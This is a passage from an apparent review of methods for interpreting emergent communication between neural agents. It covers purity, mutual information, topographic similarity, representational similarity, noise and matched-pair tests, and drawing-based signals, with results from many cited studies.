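Purity shows why this is necessary. Any one-to-one code for the four objects has a purity of 100% for both colour and shape, because each group contains one object. Every shuffle also scores 100%, so the score is no evidence that the code is based on either. With the ambiguous code, which uses one message for red objects and another for blue ones, purity is 100% for colour, and the shuffles average 67%. In Lazaridou and colleagues' 2016 photograph game, a sender that used 58 symbols had a purity of 46%, against 19% expected by chance. Senders with two symbols had about 20%, against about 5%. Part of the 58-symbol sender's higher purity therefore came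 from its smaller groups.

Estimates of mutual information from a finite sample also tend to be above zero, even if the messages are random. In experiments, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) found an average mutual information between random messages and the sender's next action of 0.001 with four messages and two actions, and 0.016 with ten messages and eight actions. *CtD* uses adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance.

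Of the 24 ways to shuffle a one-to-one code for four objects, 8 have a topographic similarity of 1 and 16 have −0.5, so the average is zero. Because a third of the shuffles get a perfect score, a score of 1 on four objects is very little evidence that a code is not arbitrary. Perfect scores by chance become rare with more objects.

Shuffling does not rule out structure that existed before training. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports an average topographic similarity of 0.04 for untrained agents. Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) also found that untrained networks gave somewhat similar messages to similar objects, which they attribute to neural networks tending to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. To show that a protocol's structure came from the game, a researcher also has to compare the protocol with the messages of untrained agents.

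The score of a perfect code also varies. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had two language models communicate about strings of four letters, each with eight possible values, in messages of twelve binary symbols. A perfectly regular code, which gives each letter its own block of three symbols, scores only 0.497, because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols, and this weakens the correlation. In a second game's perfect code, the string is read as a number and written in binary. This code scores 0.183, because changing one letter can change symbols across the whole message. Anand and colleagues therefore report each score as a fraction of the perfect code's score on the same objects.

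A code can also follow a rule and still score low. One letter of every holistic code for the four objects marks the diagonal pairs, for example with "b" for the red circle and the blue square and "a" for the other two. A person could learn this rule in a minute, but the letter has no mutual information with colour alone or with shape alone. Korbak and colleagues tested this problem on a larger scale with nine codes they wrote themselves, mostly for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. Six of the codes were systematic but combined the features in more complex ways, such as sending the sum and difference of two numbers that stood for colour and shape. Topographic similarity and most of the other measures gave low scores to several of these six codes.

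Only one of the seven measures, tree reconstruction error, gave high scores to all six. It searches for the rule that best builds each message from parts, then measures the remaining error. The result depends on which rules the search allows. When Korbak and colleagues let a flexible neural network supply the rule, even random codes seemed systematic. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) offers a simpler remedy: merge each pair of attributes into one and take the highest topographic similarity that results. A search over many pairs will find a better score by luck, so the shuffled messages need the same search.

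### From attributes to pixels

Lazaridou and colleagues applied these measures to agents that saw lists of attributes and to agents that saw raw pixels. The agents that saw attributes communicated about concepts such as cats and sofas. Their topographic similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.26 as the maximum message length went from two symbols to ten. With ten symbols, 32% of the mammals had messages that began with the same two symbols, and 36% of the vehicles shared a different beginning.

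The second group saw computer-generated pictures of a single object. The object's shape, colour and location varied, as did the colour of the floor. Their vision networks had no previous training. The researchers compared the messages with these four attributes in four versions of the game.

| Game | Wrong candidates | Accuracy on new pictures | Distinct messages | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
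| A: both agents see the same picture | 19 | 93.6% | 1,068 | 0.13 |
| B: both agents see the same picture | 1 | 93.4% | 13 | 0.006 |
| C: the object's location differs between the agents | 1 | 85.7% | 8 | 0.07 |
| D: as C, with equal numbers of colours and shapes | 1 | 89.9% | 5 | 0.06 |

Games A and B had almost the same accuracy, although guessing would give 5% in game A and 50% in game B. In game A, the beginning of the message varied with the object's horizontal position and the end with its vertical position. In game B, the researchers could not relate the 13 messages to the attributes. All four correlations were statistically significant, including the one of 0.006. The 3,000 training pictures in game B form about 4.5 million pairs, so a test can detect a relationship far too weak to help anyone interpret the messages.

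The five messages in game D sorted the objects perfectly by colour, so their purity for colour was 100%, and a person could learn the code from five examples. Yet its topographic similarity was only 0.06, because the distance between scenes counted all four attributes and the messages depended only on colour. On topographic similarity alone, this code looks little better than the unreadable one in game B.

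Lazaridou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the sender's internal representation of the picture. In game D, the classifiers identified the object's location 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, even though the messages were about colour. Information that a classifier can find in the sender may therefore never reach the receiver.

Choosing a distance between inputs is a problem when the inputs are photographs. *Emergent Communication* (2022) compared images by the outputs of a trained vision network and, separately, by labelled attributes. Topographic similarity did not rise along with the agents' success on new images under either distance.

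### Extracting rules automatically

None of these scores shows what each word means. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) criticizes topographic similarity for not linking any word to any concept. Lazaridou and colleagues found the meanings of prefixes and positions by inspecting the messages. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) automate part of this inspection in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*.

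Their algorithm first groups the inputs by the value of one attribute, such as "the first shape is a circle", and collects the messages for each group. It then looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. If several positions vary together, it records them as a combination. It discards positions that have the same symbol across all groups, because they cannot distinguish attribute values. The output is a list of patterns, each with the attribute values that its inputs share.

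Vanderplaetse and colleagues tried this on ten senders and ten receivers communicating about Feng and colleagues' pictures of two shapes. They compared three ways of passing the vision network's output to the agents. Accuracy was between 24% and 36%, topographic similarity was between 0.13 and 0.24, and the algorithm found 6, 8 or 10 rules per sender. In the version with 6 rules, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed. The other three showed whether both shapes were filled and sometimes which shapes they were, but no message indicated the shapes' relative positions. This version averaged the vision network's output over the picture, which removes spatial detail. The rules therefore help explain why its accuracy was only 24%.

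The second test used photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas. Accuracy was 94% to 95%, topographic similarity was close to zero, and the algorithm found 12 to 25 rules per sender. More rules did not mean a more systematic protocol. One sender's rules worked like a codebook, each pairing a whole combination of symbols with a single attribute value, such as skateboarding.

When one attribute determines another, the algorithm sometimes leaves a value unspecified. It also requires a symbol to be the same in every message of a group, so one exception can hide a rule. For the two-shape pictures, the researchers dealt with this by discarding any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a combination.

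Boldt and Mortensen (2025) use mutual information in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* because it tolerates exceptions. Their algorithm calculates it for every pairing of a symbol sequence with a set of meanings, selects the pairing with the highest value, removes the cases that pairing explains, and repeats. In one game, it paired the symbol 32 with "circle" and the sequence 3, 6 with "not gray". Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language invented by agents, so they tested the algorithm on artificial languages whose dictionaries they had written. It recovered form and meaning much better than methods borrowed from machine translation, but did worse when the corpus was small or one form expressed several meanings at once.

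### A message can be informative without having any effect

So far the analysis has concerned only the sender. A receiver may ignore even a message that reveals a lot about the input. Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for a statistical relationship between an agent's messages and its own observations or actions, and "positive listening" for an effect of the messages on the other agent's behaviour.

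In a discrimination game, the message is the receiver's only clue to the target, so success above chance requires both that the sender's messages carry information about the target and that the receiver uses it. The distinction between these two conditions matters when agents have other information and other things to do. Lowe and colleagues used games in which two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and then each chose an action. The payoffs changed at random every round, and the agents' interests only partly agreed.

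To measure signalling, the researchers calculated speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It averaged 0.20 in the smallest games and 0.54 in the largest, far above the values for random messages, so one agent clearly seemed to be announcing what it would do. They then trained new agents, replacing every message with a random one before it reached the partner. Speaker consistency was just as high, at 0.20 and 0.60, and the rewards were practically the same.

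This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. These layers learned to separate situations by the action each one called for, so even an untrained message output varied with the action. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages a separate network, speaker consistency fell to 0.03 and 0.02.

The measure of listening was the causal influence of communication, which is how much the other agent's action probabilities change when the message varies and everything else in the situation stays fixed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the result was within 2% of the value for no effect.

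A measure can also make the reverse error and miss listening that does occur. An older measure of listening, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, averaged over all rounds. If the first agent always announces its action truthfully and the second always makes the best reply, the message affects the second agent's choice in many rounds. But because the payoffs are random, each announcement leads to each reply equally often, so the average shows no relationship. Causal influence avoids this error because it compares different messages within the same situation.

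Removing the messages altogether is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, so a receiver might do worse without messages even if it had learned nothing from them. Kaszyński removed one symbol at a time, which is more informative. Accuracy fell by about 15% on the property that the symbol encoded and by less than 3% on the others, whereas a general disruption would probably have affected the properties more evenly.

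### Unlisted and correlated features

Purity, mutual information and both methods of rule extraction can detect only features that the analyst has listed. If a sender reports the brightness of a corner pixel but the list contains only colour and shape, the protocol will look random or, if brightness varies with colour, like a poor colour code. Topographic similarity has the same limitation, because the analyst has to choose how to measure distance between inputs.

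*EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026) avoids the list by training an image generator to draw each photograph from its message. It then compares the drawings for new messages with the original photographs. On one measure of visual similarity, the drawings scored 0.25, compared with 0.02 for random messages and 0.44 for human captions. The paper also tests pairs of candidate images whose messages were equally distant from the original's, so message distance could not distinguish them. The drawing was closer to the visually similar candidate 78% to 80% of the time.

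The messages therefore contained visual information that topographic similarity misses, but the method does not yet identify whether that information was about objects, layout or texture. Image generators also fill in plausible details, so if most green photographs in the training set show cows in fields, a message that means only "green" could produce a convincing cow.

The same difficulty affects features that are on the list. Kaszyński varied the ball's colour, the lighting and the starting position independently of its elasticity, so messages that vary with elasticity cannot simply reflect one of those. But elasticity affects how high the ball bounces, and a sender that reports bounce height would produce nearly the same figures as one that infers elasticity.

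If the corner pixel is bright in both pictures of red objects and dark in both pictures of blue ones, the first letter of the compositional code carries exactly as much information about the pixel as about colour, 1 bit each. Shuffling the messages cannot show which of the two the letter is based on, because it breaks the letter's relationship with both.

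## Changing the inputs to find what the agents rely on

To find out whether a letter is based on colour or on a corner pixel that varies with the colour, a researcher must make pictures that separate the two, such as a red circle with a dark corner. More generally, researchers remove or alter a feature of the inputs and check whether the agents still communicate. If the agents succeed without the feature, they did not need it for those inputs. Failure is harder to interpret because, as with removed messages, any unfamiliar input can make a network fail.

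The most drastic change replaces the photographs with random noise, which removes every object. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) introduced this test and a comparison of how the two agents represent the same photographs.

### How the agents represent photographs

Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt the two games of Lazaridou and colleagues (2016), in which the agents see either the same two photographs or different photographs of the same two kinds of object. They used the same 463 kinds of object, or concepts, with 100 training photographs of each and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. They trained agents on each game 100 times with different random seeds, and counted a run as successful if the receiver was right at least 80% of the time. The same-image game had 96 successful runs, but the different-image game had only 19.

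As in the original games, a pretrained vision network first turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which each agent then converted into its own representation. Photographs of similar objects tend to have similar lists. Since the two candidates always showed different concepts, Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve these similarities in their representations.

To check, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) traces to a 2008 method for studying the activity of populations of neurons. Two systems may represent an image with different numbers of values, so one cannot compare the values directly, but one can compare which images each system treats as alike. The calculation is the one used for topographic similarity, but with two systems' representations of the same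 images in place of inputs and messages:

RSA(A, B) = rank correlation of sim(aᵢ, aⱼ) with sim(bᵢ, bⱼ), over all pairs i < j,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' representations of image i. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Two of the pairs that changed most between the input and the sender show what the method detects.

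| Pair of photographs | Similarity in the input | In the sender | In the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two avocados | 0.82 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| A cabin in a field and a telephone | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The vision network rates the avocados as the more similar pair, while both agents rate the cabin and the telephone as more similar. For these two pairs, the agents' rankings match each other but not the ranking based on their input. The scores for the full test set of 4,610 photographs were less extreme but followed the same pattern.

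| Game | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same image, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, the successful agents drifted further from the input than the few that failed. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that agents have to drift to establish communication. The different-image game does not support this, since its failed agents were slightly further from the input than the successful ones.

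Photographs of the same concept were less alike in the sender than in the input. In the input, their similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above that of an average pair. In the sender, it was 0.57 above after the same-image game and 1.07 after the different-image game. This counts against a harmless explanation for the drift, that the agents stopped distinguishing between things they never had to tell apart in the game. If that were the cause, photographs of different dogs, for example, would have become more alike. For broader classes such as mammals, similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.30 in the same-image game but rose to 0.75 in the different-image game.

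These figures are better evidence about concepts than the RSA scores. Only about 0.2% of the pairs in the test set show the same concept, so an RSA score depends almost entirely on how a system arranges different concepts. A score of 0.33 also has no fixed meaning. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of more than 50 similarity measures, warns that a score between the extremes usually does not directly show how similar two models are.

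A low similarity score also doesn't prove that information is missing. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that representations which serve a network equally well can have very different patterns of similarity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that how difficult a feature is to compute can distort comparisons between networks made with representational similarity analysis (RSA), regardless of which tasks the networks share.

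### Noise instead of photographs

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two images. To test this, they gave trained agents pairs of random vectors, with each number drawn from a normal distribution, in place of the vision network's output. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Same-image test | Different-image test | Noise test |
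|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Agents trained on different images scored higher when tested on noise than on the game they were trained to play. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had not extracted "any concept-level information" during training. However, the percentages come only from the best run of each game, so they don't show how often training leads to this result.

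In a further test, they sampled 1,000 noise pairs and showed each pair to the sender twice, switching the target the second time. In both games, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They take this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs, as it would if its symbols meant "the brighter one" and "the darker one", rather than describing the target alone.

This inference depends on how many symbols the sender uses. A sender that ignored the other vector and spread its descriptions evenly over 100 symbols would also change its symbol for 99% of the pairs, but with only two symbols it would do so for half of them. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns with vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols, which supports their interpretation, but they give no separate figures for this test.

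### A replication with newer vision features

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without human labels. The agents trained on photographs of everyday scenes, and both candidates came from the same category. Unlike in the 2018 study, the sender saw only the target. Over 15 runs, sender and receiver again grew more alike while both drifted from the input, and they could again communicate about noise. The drift also occurred with two other vision networks and with all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length tested.

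They also tested the agents on Winoground, 400 pairs of photographs whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". The agents saw only the photographs. They did much worse than on ordinary photographs and about as well as on noise. Even the successes are weak evidence that the messages described who did what to whom, because the two photographs in a pair usually also differ in background and colour.

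Topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.838 with the alignment between sender and receiver. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that structured messages make it easier for the receiver to match the sender's representations, which would make topographic similarity an indirect measure of alignment. If so, a change to the game that raises topographic similarity may make the agents' representations more alike without making them represent the world any better. The correlation alone cannot establish which causes which, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend reporting both topographic similarity and alignment.

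They then tried to prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training loss:

(1 − RSA(sender, receiver)) + (1 − RSA(sender, input)) + (1 − RSA(receiver, input)).

The first term alone would not have been enough, because two agents can agree perfectly after both have stopped representing the input accurately. With all three terms, every alignment score stayed high throughout training, topographic similarity rose, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change. But accuracy on Winoground did not improve, and the agents still performed above chance on noise.

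The penalty applies to the agents' representations, not their messages, so a sender can represent two dogs as similar and still choose its symbol based on something else in the representation. Keeping the representations close to the input makes conceptual information available to the agents but does not encourage them to communicate it.

### What success on noise implies

Success on noise shows that a protocol works on inputs without objects, but not that the agents ignore objects when objects are present. Mihai and Hare find the result unsurprising because a hash of low-level content works for any input, but a code based on concepts can also work for noise.

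Suppose a sender has learned 20 useful concepts, each with a typical vector, and names the concept whose typical vector is closest to the target. A random vector depicts nothing, but it is closer to one typical vector than to the rest, and a receiver with the same concepts will match it to the same one. If random vectors fall evenly among the 20 concepts, two of them will get different symbols 95% of the time, and the receiver will then be right. In the other 5% it has to guess, so its accuracy is 97.5%. This is higher than the 95% that Bouchacourt and Baroni observed, even though the sender uses only concepts.

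Their own results also suggest that the agents retained some conceptual information. To succeed when shown different photographs of the same concept, the agents must rely on something such photographs tend to share, even if it is as crude as an outdoor background. They succeeded 83% of the time after training with different photographs, and 72% of the time after training with identical ones. The sender's representations of photographs of the same concept also remained more alike than those of average pairs. This evidence better supports the claim that training weakened conceptual information than the claim that it left none.

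The results for agents with the alignment penalty support the same conclusion. These agents still succeeded on noise, even though their representations preserved most of the similarities among photographs found with DINOv2. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tentatively attribute this success to the agents' alignment on the noise itself, which was 0.543 with the penalty and 0.428 without it. The sender never saw the other candidate, so it also could not have relied on comparing the two. The ability to compare arbitrary pairs is therefore only one way to succeed on noise.

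The test is stronger when the noise passes through the vision network. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained agents, including their vision networks, on 1.3 million photographs without using labels. In each round, the sender sent one of 2,048 symbols and the receiver chose among 128 photographs. Some pairs of agents saw the same photograph, while in other pairs each agent saw its own cropped, recoloured and blurred version. The researchers also varied whether the agents shared a vision network. For the noise test, they generated images of random pixels.

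| Training views | Vision networks | New photographs, known classes | New classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered separately | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered separately | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

On noise, the agents trained on altered views did no better than guessing, which gives 0.8%. Those trained on identical views were better at the game but also succeeded on noise. Dessì and colleagues attribute their success on noise to an opaque code, perhaps for the brightness of particular pixels.

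The researchers also compared the agents' symbols with the labels of the photographs. They found no significant relationship for the agents that scored 84.7% on noise, but they did find one for the agents that scored 43.4%, which was still more than 50 times better than chance. Agents can therefore succeed on noise even when their symbols partly follow categories.

A classifier trained on the sender's vision features provides stronger evidence that the agents trained on identical views had learned little about objects. It identified the class of fewer than 5% of photographs using these agents' features, compared with about 60% using features from agents trained on altered views. Dessì and colleagues caution that failing on noise does not prove that symbols have meanings a person would recognise, because agents could rely on something like a background texture, which is absent from noise but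 has nothing to do with the object.

### Which categories can support a shared word

Agents can easily communicate about noise only because both receive the same noise. If each received its own random vector, no protocol could do better than chance. A word for a category has to work for examples that neither agent has seen before. *Lexical Consensus* (June 2026) measures how well words do this depending on the category's perceptual coherence, meaning how alike its members appear to the agent's vision network.

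In the study, artificial agents learned nonsense words, such as "slithy", from five example images each. They then had to choose among three words for a new image, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The agents were right 94% of the time when each word stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs or ships. When each word covered two categories, accuracy was 85% if the vision network produced similar features for the two, 65% if the features were an intermediate distance apart, and 53% if they were very different. When random vectors replaced the image features, accuracy fell to 30%, because a new vector had nothing in common with the five examples.

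Categories that look alike are often related in meaning too, so a second experiment separated the effects of appearance and meaning. It used 100 pairs of categories and measured relatedness in meaning with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. Accuracy was 88% for pairs that looked similar and 82% for pairs that did not, whether or not they were related in meaning. Visual distance explained 24.5% of the variation that meaning left unexplained, while meaning explained 0.2% of the variation that visual distance left unexplained. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a category that makes sense to people can be hard for agents to name if the agents' vision network represents its members as dissimilar.

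There is much less evidence on whether agents then settle on a shared word. In a test using only ordinary single categories, agents that had learned from different examples all chose the same word for 93% of images even without feedback from each other, and for 98% with feedback. The study did not test agreement on incoherent categories. It also supplied the words, so it doesn't show which categories agents would choose to name by themselves.

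### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with noise, which requires no labels, and to leave the tests that require control over the pictures until last. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) ran most of this sequence in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*. Their agents used fixed, existing vision networks, and the sender's message was a list of 64 numbers instead of symbols. Some pairs of agents used the same vision network, and others used different ones.

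| Test | Same vision network | Different vision networks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | At chance | At chance | 1.6% |
| New photographs of known classes | 99% | 99% | 1.6% |
| Known classes, all candidates from one class | 47% | 49% | 3.1% |
| New classes | 95% | 82% | 1.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 98% | 48% | 1.6% |

**Noise.** Researchers should test agents on both random pixels and random vectors fed in after the vision network. Agents may fail on random pixels because the vision network gives nearly the same output for every noise image, leaving the sender little to distinguish. This could explain the results of Mahaut and colleagues, whose vision networks had learned to represent photographs before the game began. As the example with 20 concepts shows, agents that succeed on random vectors may still use a conceptual code. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent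 Communication* (2025) uses a milder test, adding noise to the features of real photographs. Learning to cope with missing symbols did not make agents more robust to this noise.

Testing agents on new images of known classes detects a protocol that has merely memorised its training pictures. It does not separate concepts from low-level properties, because a code based on low-level properties can also work on new photographs. Among the agents of Dessì and colleagues, those with the most opaque code had the highest score. The test is more informative when all candidates come from one class, because a message that contained only the class would then leave the receiver guessing. The 47% and 49% in the table therefore show that the messages also carried details of the individual photograph.

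The researcher can also alter the new images. Mahaut and colleagues changed the photographs for both agents at once and found that blurring reduced accuracy much more than removing colour, changing colours or resizing did. They note that blurring also makes objects harder for people to recognise. The result fits a code based on objects, but it fits one based on texture equally well, because blurring also removes fine texture.

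A high score on new classes of object can easily mislead. In Dessì and colleagues' study, the accuracy of agents trained on identical views fell only from 91.2% to 90.8%, because they relied on brightness, which is as useful for an unfamiliar animal as for a familiar one. The agents with more interpretable symbols lost about nine percentage points, a moderate drop that one would expect if the symbols stood for categories that fit the new objects only roughly. A high score on the face test can mislead in a similar way. Mahaut and colleagues' agents had trained on photographs of all sorts of objects. A message meaning "a face" could not pick one face out of 64, yet pairs with the same vision network chose correctly 98% of the time. The researchers suspect that pairs with different networks are less likely to settle on low-level features.

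Changing the task can also expose a narrow code. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) took agents trained on games about single targets and tested them on games about sets of objects or about concepts. These agents did poorly, which the paper attributes to messages based on accidental patterns in the input. Agents trained on sets or concepts, however, could also communicate about single targets.

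Of the four tests, only comparing **matched pairs that differ in one feature** can identify the feature a signal depends on. If red objects always had a bright corner pixel in training and blue objects always had a dark one, the first letter of the compositional code could stand for either the color or the pixel. The researcher therefore makes the two missing combinations, red objects with a dark corner pixel and blue objects with a bright one.

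| Picture | Message if the sender follows colour | Message if it follows the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, bright pixel (as in training) | aa | aa |
| Red circle, dark pixel | aa | ba |
| Blue circle, bright pixel | ba | aa |
| Blue circle, dark pixel (as in training) | ba | ba |

The first letter may also depend on both the colour and the pixel. For example, the sender may use "a" only when the object is red and the pixel is bright. Both new pictures would then get a message beginning with "b", so the researcher needs all four combinations to tell the possibilities apart. The researcher also needs all four to test the letter that marks the diagonal pairs in a holistic code, because it changes when only the colour or only the shape changes, but not when both do.

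To test whether the receiver uses the feature, the researcher changes only what the sender sees. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with 1,000 pairs of questions for language models. In each pair, the receiver's own information stays the same, but one fact known only to the sender changes, and the correct answer changes with it. If the receiver's answer changes to match, the information must have come through the message. With pictures, the receiver would see the same candidates twice, once with the message for the red circle and once with the message for the blue one.

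Matched pairs require pictures that the researcher can generate or edit precisely. An edit can leave traces, such as a sharp edge, and the sender may respond to those instead of the intended change. The researcher can check for this by editing an irrelevant detail in the same way and seeing whether the message changes. Some features are also physically linked, like elasticity and bounce height in Kaszyński's videos. But bounce height also depends on where the ball starts, so a researcher could choose starting positions that make two balls of different elasticity bounce equally high. If the sender gives the same message for both balls, the message probably depends on the height.

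## Measuring visual resemblance in signals that agents draw

The tests so far concern what a signal means, not its form, because the letter "a" looks no more like a red circle than "b" does. If the sender draws instead, a researcher can measure how closely the drawing resembles the picture it stands for, and whether the resemblance grows or fades during training.

A code made of drawings can still be arbitrary. Swapping the drawings of dogs and cats would make a pair of agents communicate less well only if the receiver's visual system already connected a drawing of a dog with photographs of dogs. Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023), in *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, cite evidence that ordinary vision makes this connection. Vision networks trained only on photographs can recognise simple line drawings. So can infants, and so can adults from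 places without a tradition of picture-making. Whether agents use the connection, and whether they keep using it after long practice with the same partner, depends on how they learn.

### Drawing alone does not produce resemblance

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, built a game in which the sender sees a photograph and draws 20 straight black lines on a white canvas. For each line, the sender's network produces four numbers, the coordinates of the two ends. A pixel whose squared distance from line i is D² gets the darkness

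Rᵢ = exp(−D² / σ²),

where σ² sets the thickness of the line, and the pixel's final brightness is the product of (1 − Rᵢ) over all the lines. Brightness changes smoothly as the end of a line moves, so training can pass the receiver's error back through the drawing and adjust every stroke. The receiver looks at the drawing and at 100 photographs and picks the best match. Both agents see through the same copy of VGG16, a network that had already learned to label photographs, and training leaves it unchanged.

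Agents that trained only to win the game did so with drawings that looked like random lines. Mihai and Hare then added a second term to the training loss, which they call a perceptual loss:

Σₗ (wₗ / HₗWₗ) × Σ ‖Ŝₗ − P̂ₗ‖².

Here Ŝₗ and P̂ₗ are the normalised outputs of layer l of VGG16 for the drawing and the photograph, and the inner sum covers all positions in that layer's grid of Hₗ rows and Wₗ columns. The loss is low when VGG16 produces similar outputs for the drawing and the photograph.

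In a test of the drawings on people, six participants took the receiver's place and chose from ten photographs. In the last two rows of the table, each of the ten photographs showed a different class of object.

| Training | Lines | Trained receiver | People, right photograph | People, right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Game and perceptual loss | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
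| Game and perceptual loss | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% |
| Game with different classes, and perceptual loss | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Game with different classes, and perceptual loss | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

Guessing would find the right photograph 10% of the time, so people could not read the first set of drawings at all. Even there, as Mihai and Hare note, people were better at the class than at the exact photograph, but guessing would produce the same pattern because, in the first three rows, some of the wrong photographs could show the same class as the target. With ten classes, a random choice would get the class right about 19% of the time, which is more than the 15.0% in the first row. The 55.6% in the second row is well above chance. Each participant saw only 30 drawings per version, all from a single training run, so small differences between the rows mean little.

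Another six people were told the right answer after each drawing. On the drawings from the game-only agents, they were right in 25 of 180 rounds (13.9%), compared with the 18 expected from guessing. Mihai and Hare found this significantly better than the first group's result. The score is still poor, and they suggest that 30 rounds may be too few to learn the code.

These results show that a shared, fixed vision network is not enough to make drawings resemble their objects. The layers that the agents train can learn to connect almost any tangle of lines with a photograph. In the versions with the perceptual loss, the resemblance came from that loss, which rewards it directly.

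Several other changes made the drawings easier to recognise, though Mihai and Hare judged most of these by eye. The drawings remained unrecognisable when the perceptual loss was computed from only the first or second of five layers, but became more structured with each of the three later layers. Pretraining VGG16 on images that encourage a network to rely on shape instead of texture led to clearer outlines. Drawings of faces then showed hairstyles and glasses, whereas those made with the ordinary network had shown little more than the direction of the head. The agents had near-perfect scores with both networks, so the more legible drawings did not improve their performance. Increasing the number of lines from 30 to 50 also made objects more recognisable, but the agents' success rate fell slightly, from 71% to 69%.

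The game affected the drawings too. When the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same class, the drawings became more like emblems, with one design for the whole class. With a larger network, however, the sender again drew individual objects differently.

Mihai and Hare also overlaid the drawings from ten training runs. The drawings shared the main features of each object and differed in the details. Symbolic codes usually vary much more between runs, so these drawings seem less arbitrary, but the similarity may partly come from the pretrained vision network that all ten runs started with.

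A drawing channel is less helpful when the thing to communicate isn't a shape. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained agents to communicate how many dots a picture contained, usually from one to five. They kept the total black area within the same range for every number so that the agents could not rely on the amount of ink. The agents learned to communicate these numbers, but their drawings reflected how widely the dots were spread rather than how many there were. Mihai and colleagues conclude that the signals were mostly arbitrary, with a separate drawing for each number. For numbers above the training range, the sender reused a single drawing, usually one similar to its drawing for the highest number it had learned. However, the sender could not make one mark per dot because each drawing had a fixed number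 of lines.

### Resemblance from a shared way of seeing

Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, studied how resemblance can arise without a loss that compares the drawing with a picture. Their sender never sees a picture, only a label for the action it should get the receiver to take, such as the action for the digit 3. It then draws two curves on a canvas, to which the simulation adds random noise. Each agent learns from its own rewards, and no error signal passes from the receiver to the sender through the drawing.

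Before they communicate, five agents learn separately to respond to images of handwritten digits, with one correct action for each digit. Their drawings then gradually appear among the digits. A receiver uses the same network for both and, in the first set of simulations, gets no information about whether an image comes from the world or from another agent. A drawing that looks enough like a 3 therefore triggers the action for 3 without any agreement between the agents.

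To measure resemblance, Spiegel and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same collection of digits and showed it the agents' drawings. This "iconicity probe" gives each drawing a probability p(c) of being each digit c, and the score is the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c).

The entropy is 0 if the classifier assigns all the probability to one digit and about 3.3 bits if it assigns equal probability to all ten. Spiegel and colleagues treat drawings with low entropy as iconic and those with high entropy as abstract.

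In the first simulation, a sender earned a reward for tricking a receiver into responding, and the receiver lost points when it did. As receivers became harder to fool, senders drew more convincing digits, until they were drawing close copies, which the paper calls replicas. The sender cannot rely on the receiver to learn a new code, because the receiver loses points by responding. The sender can only exploit the responses that the receiver needs for real digits.

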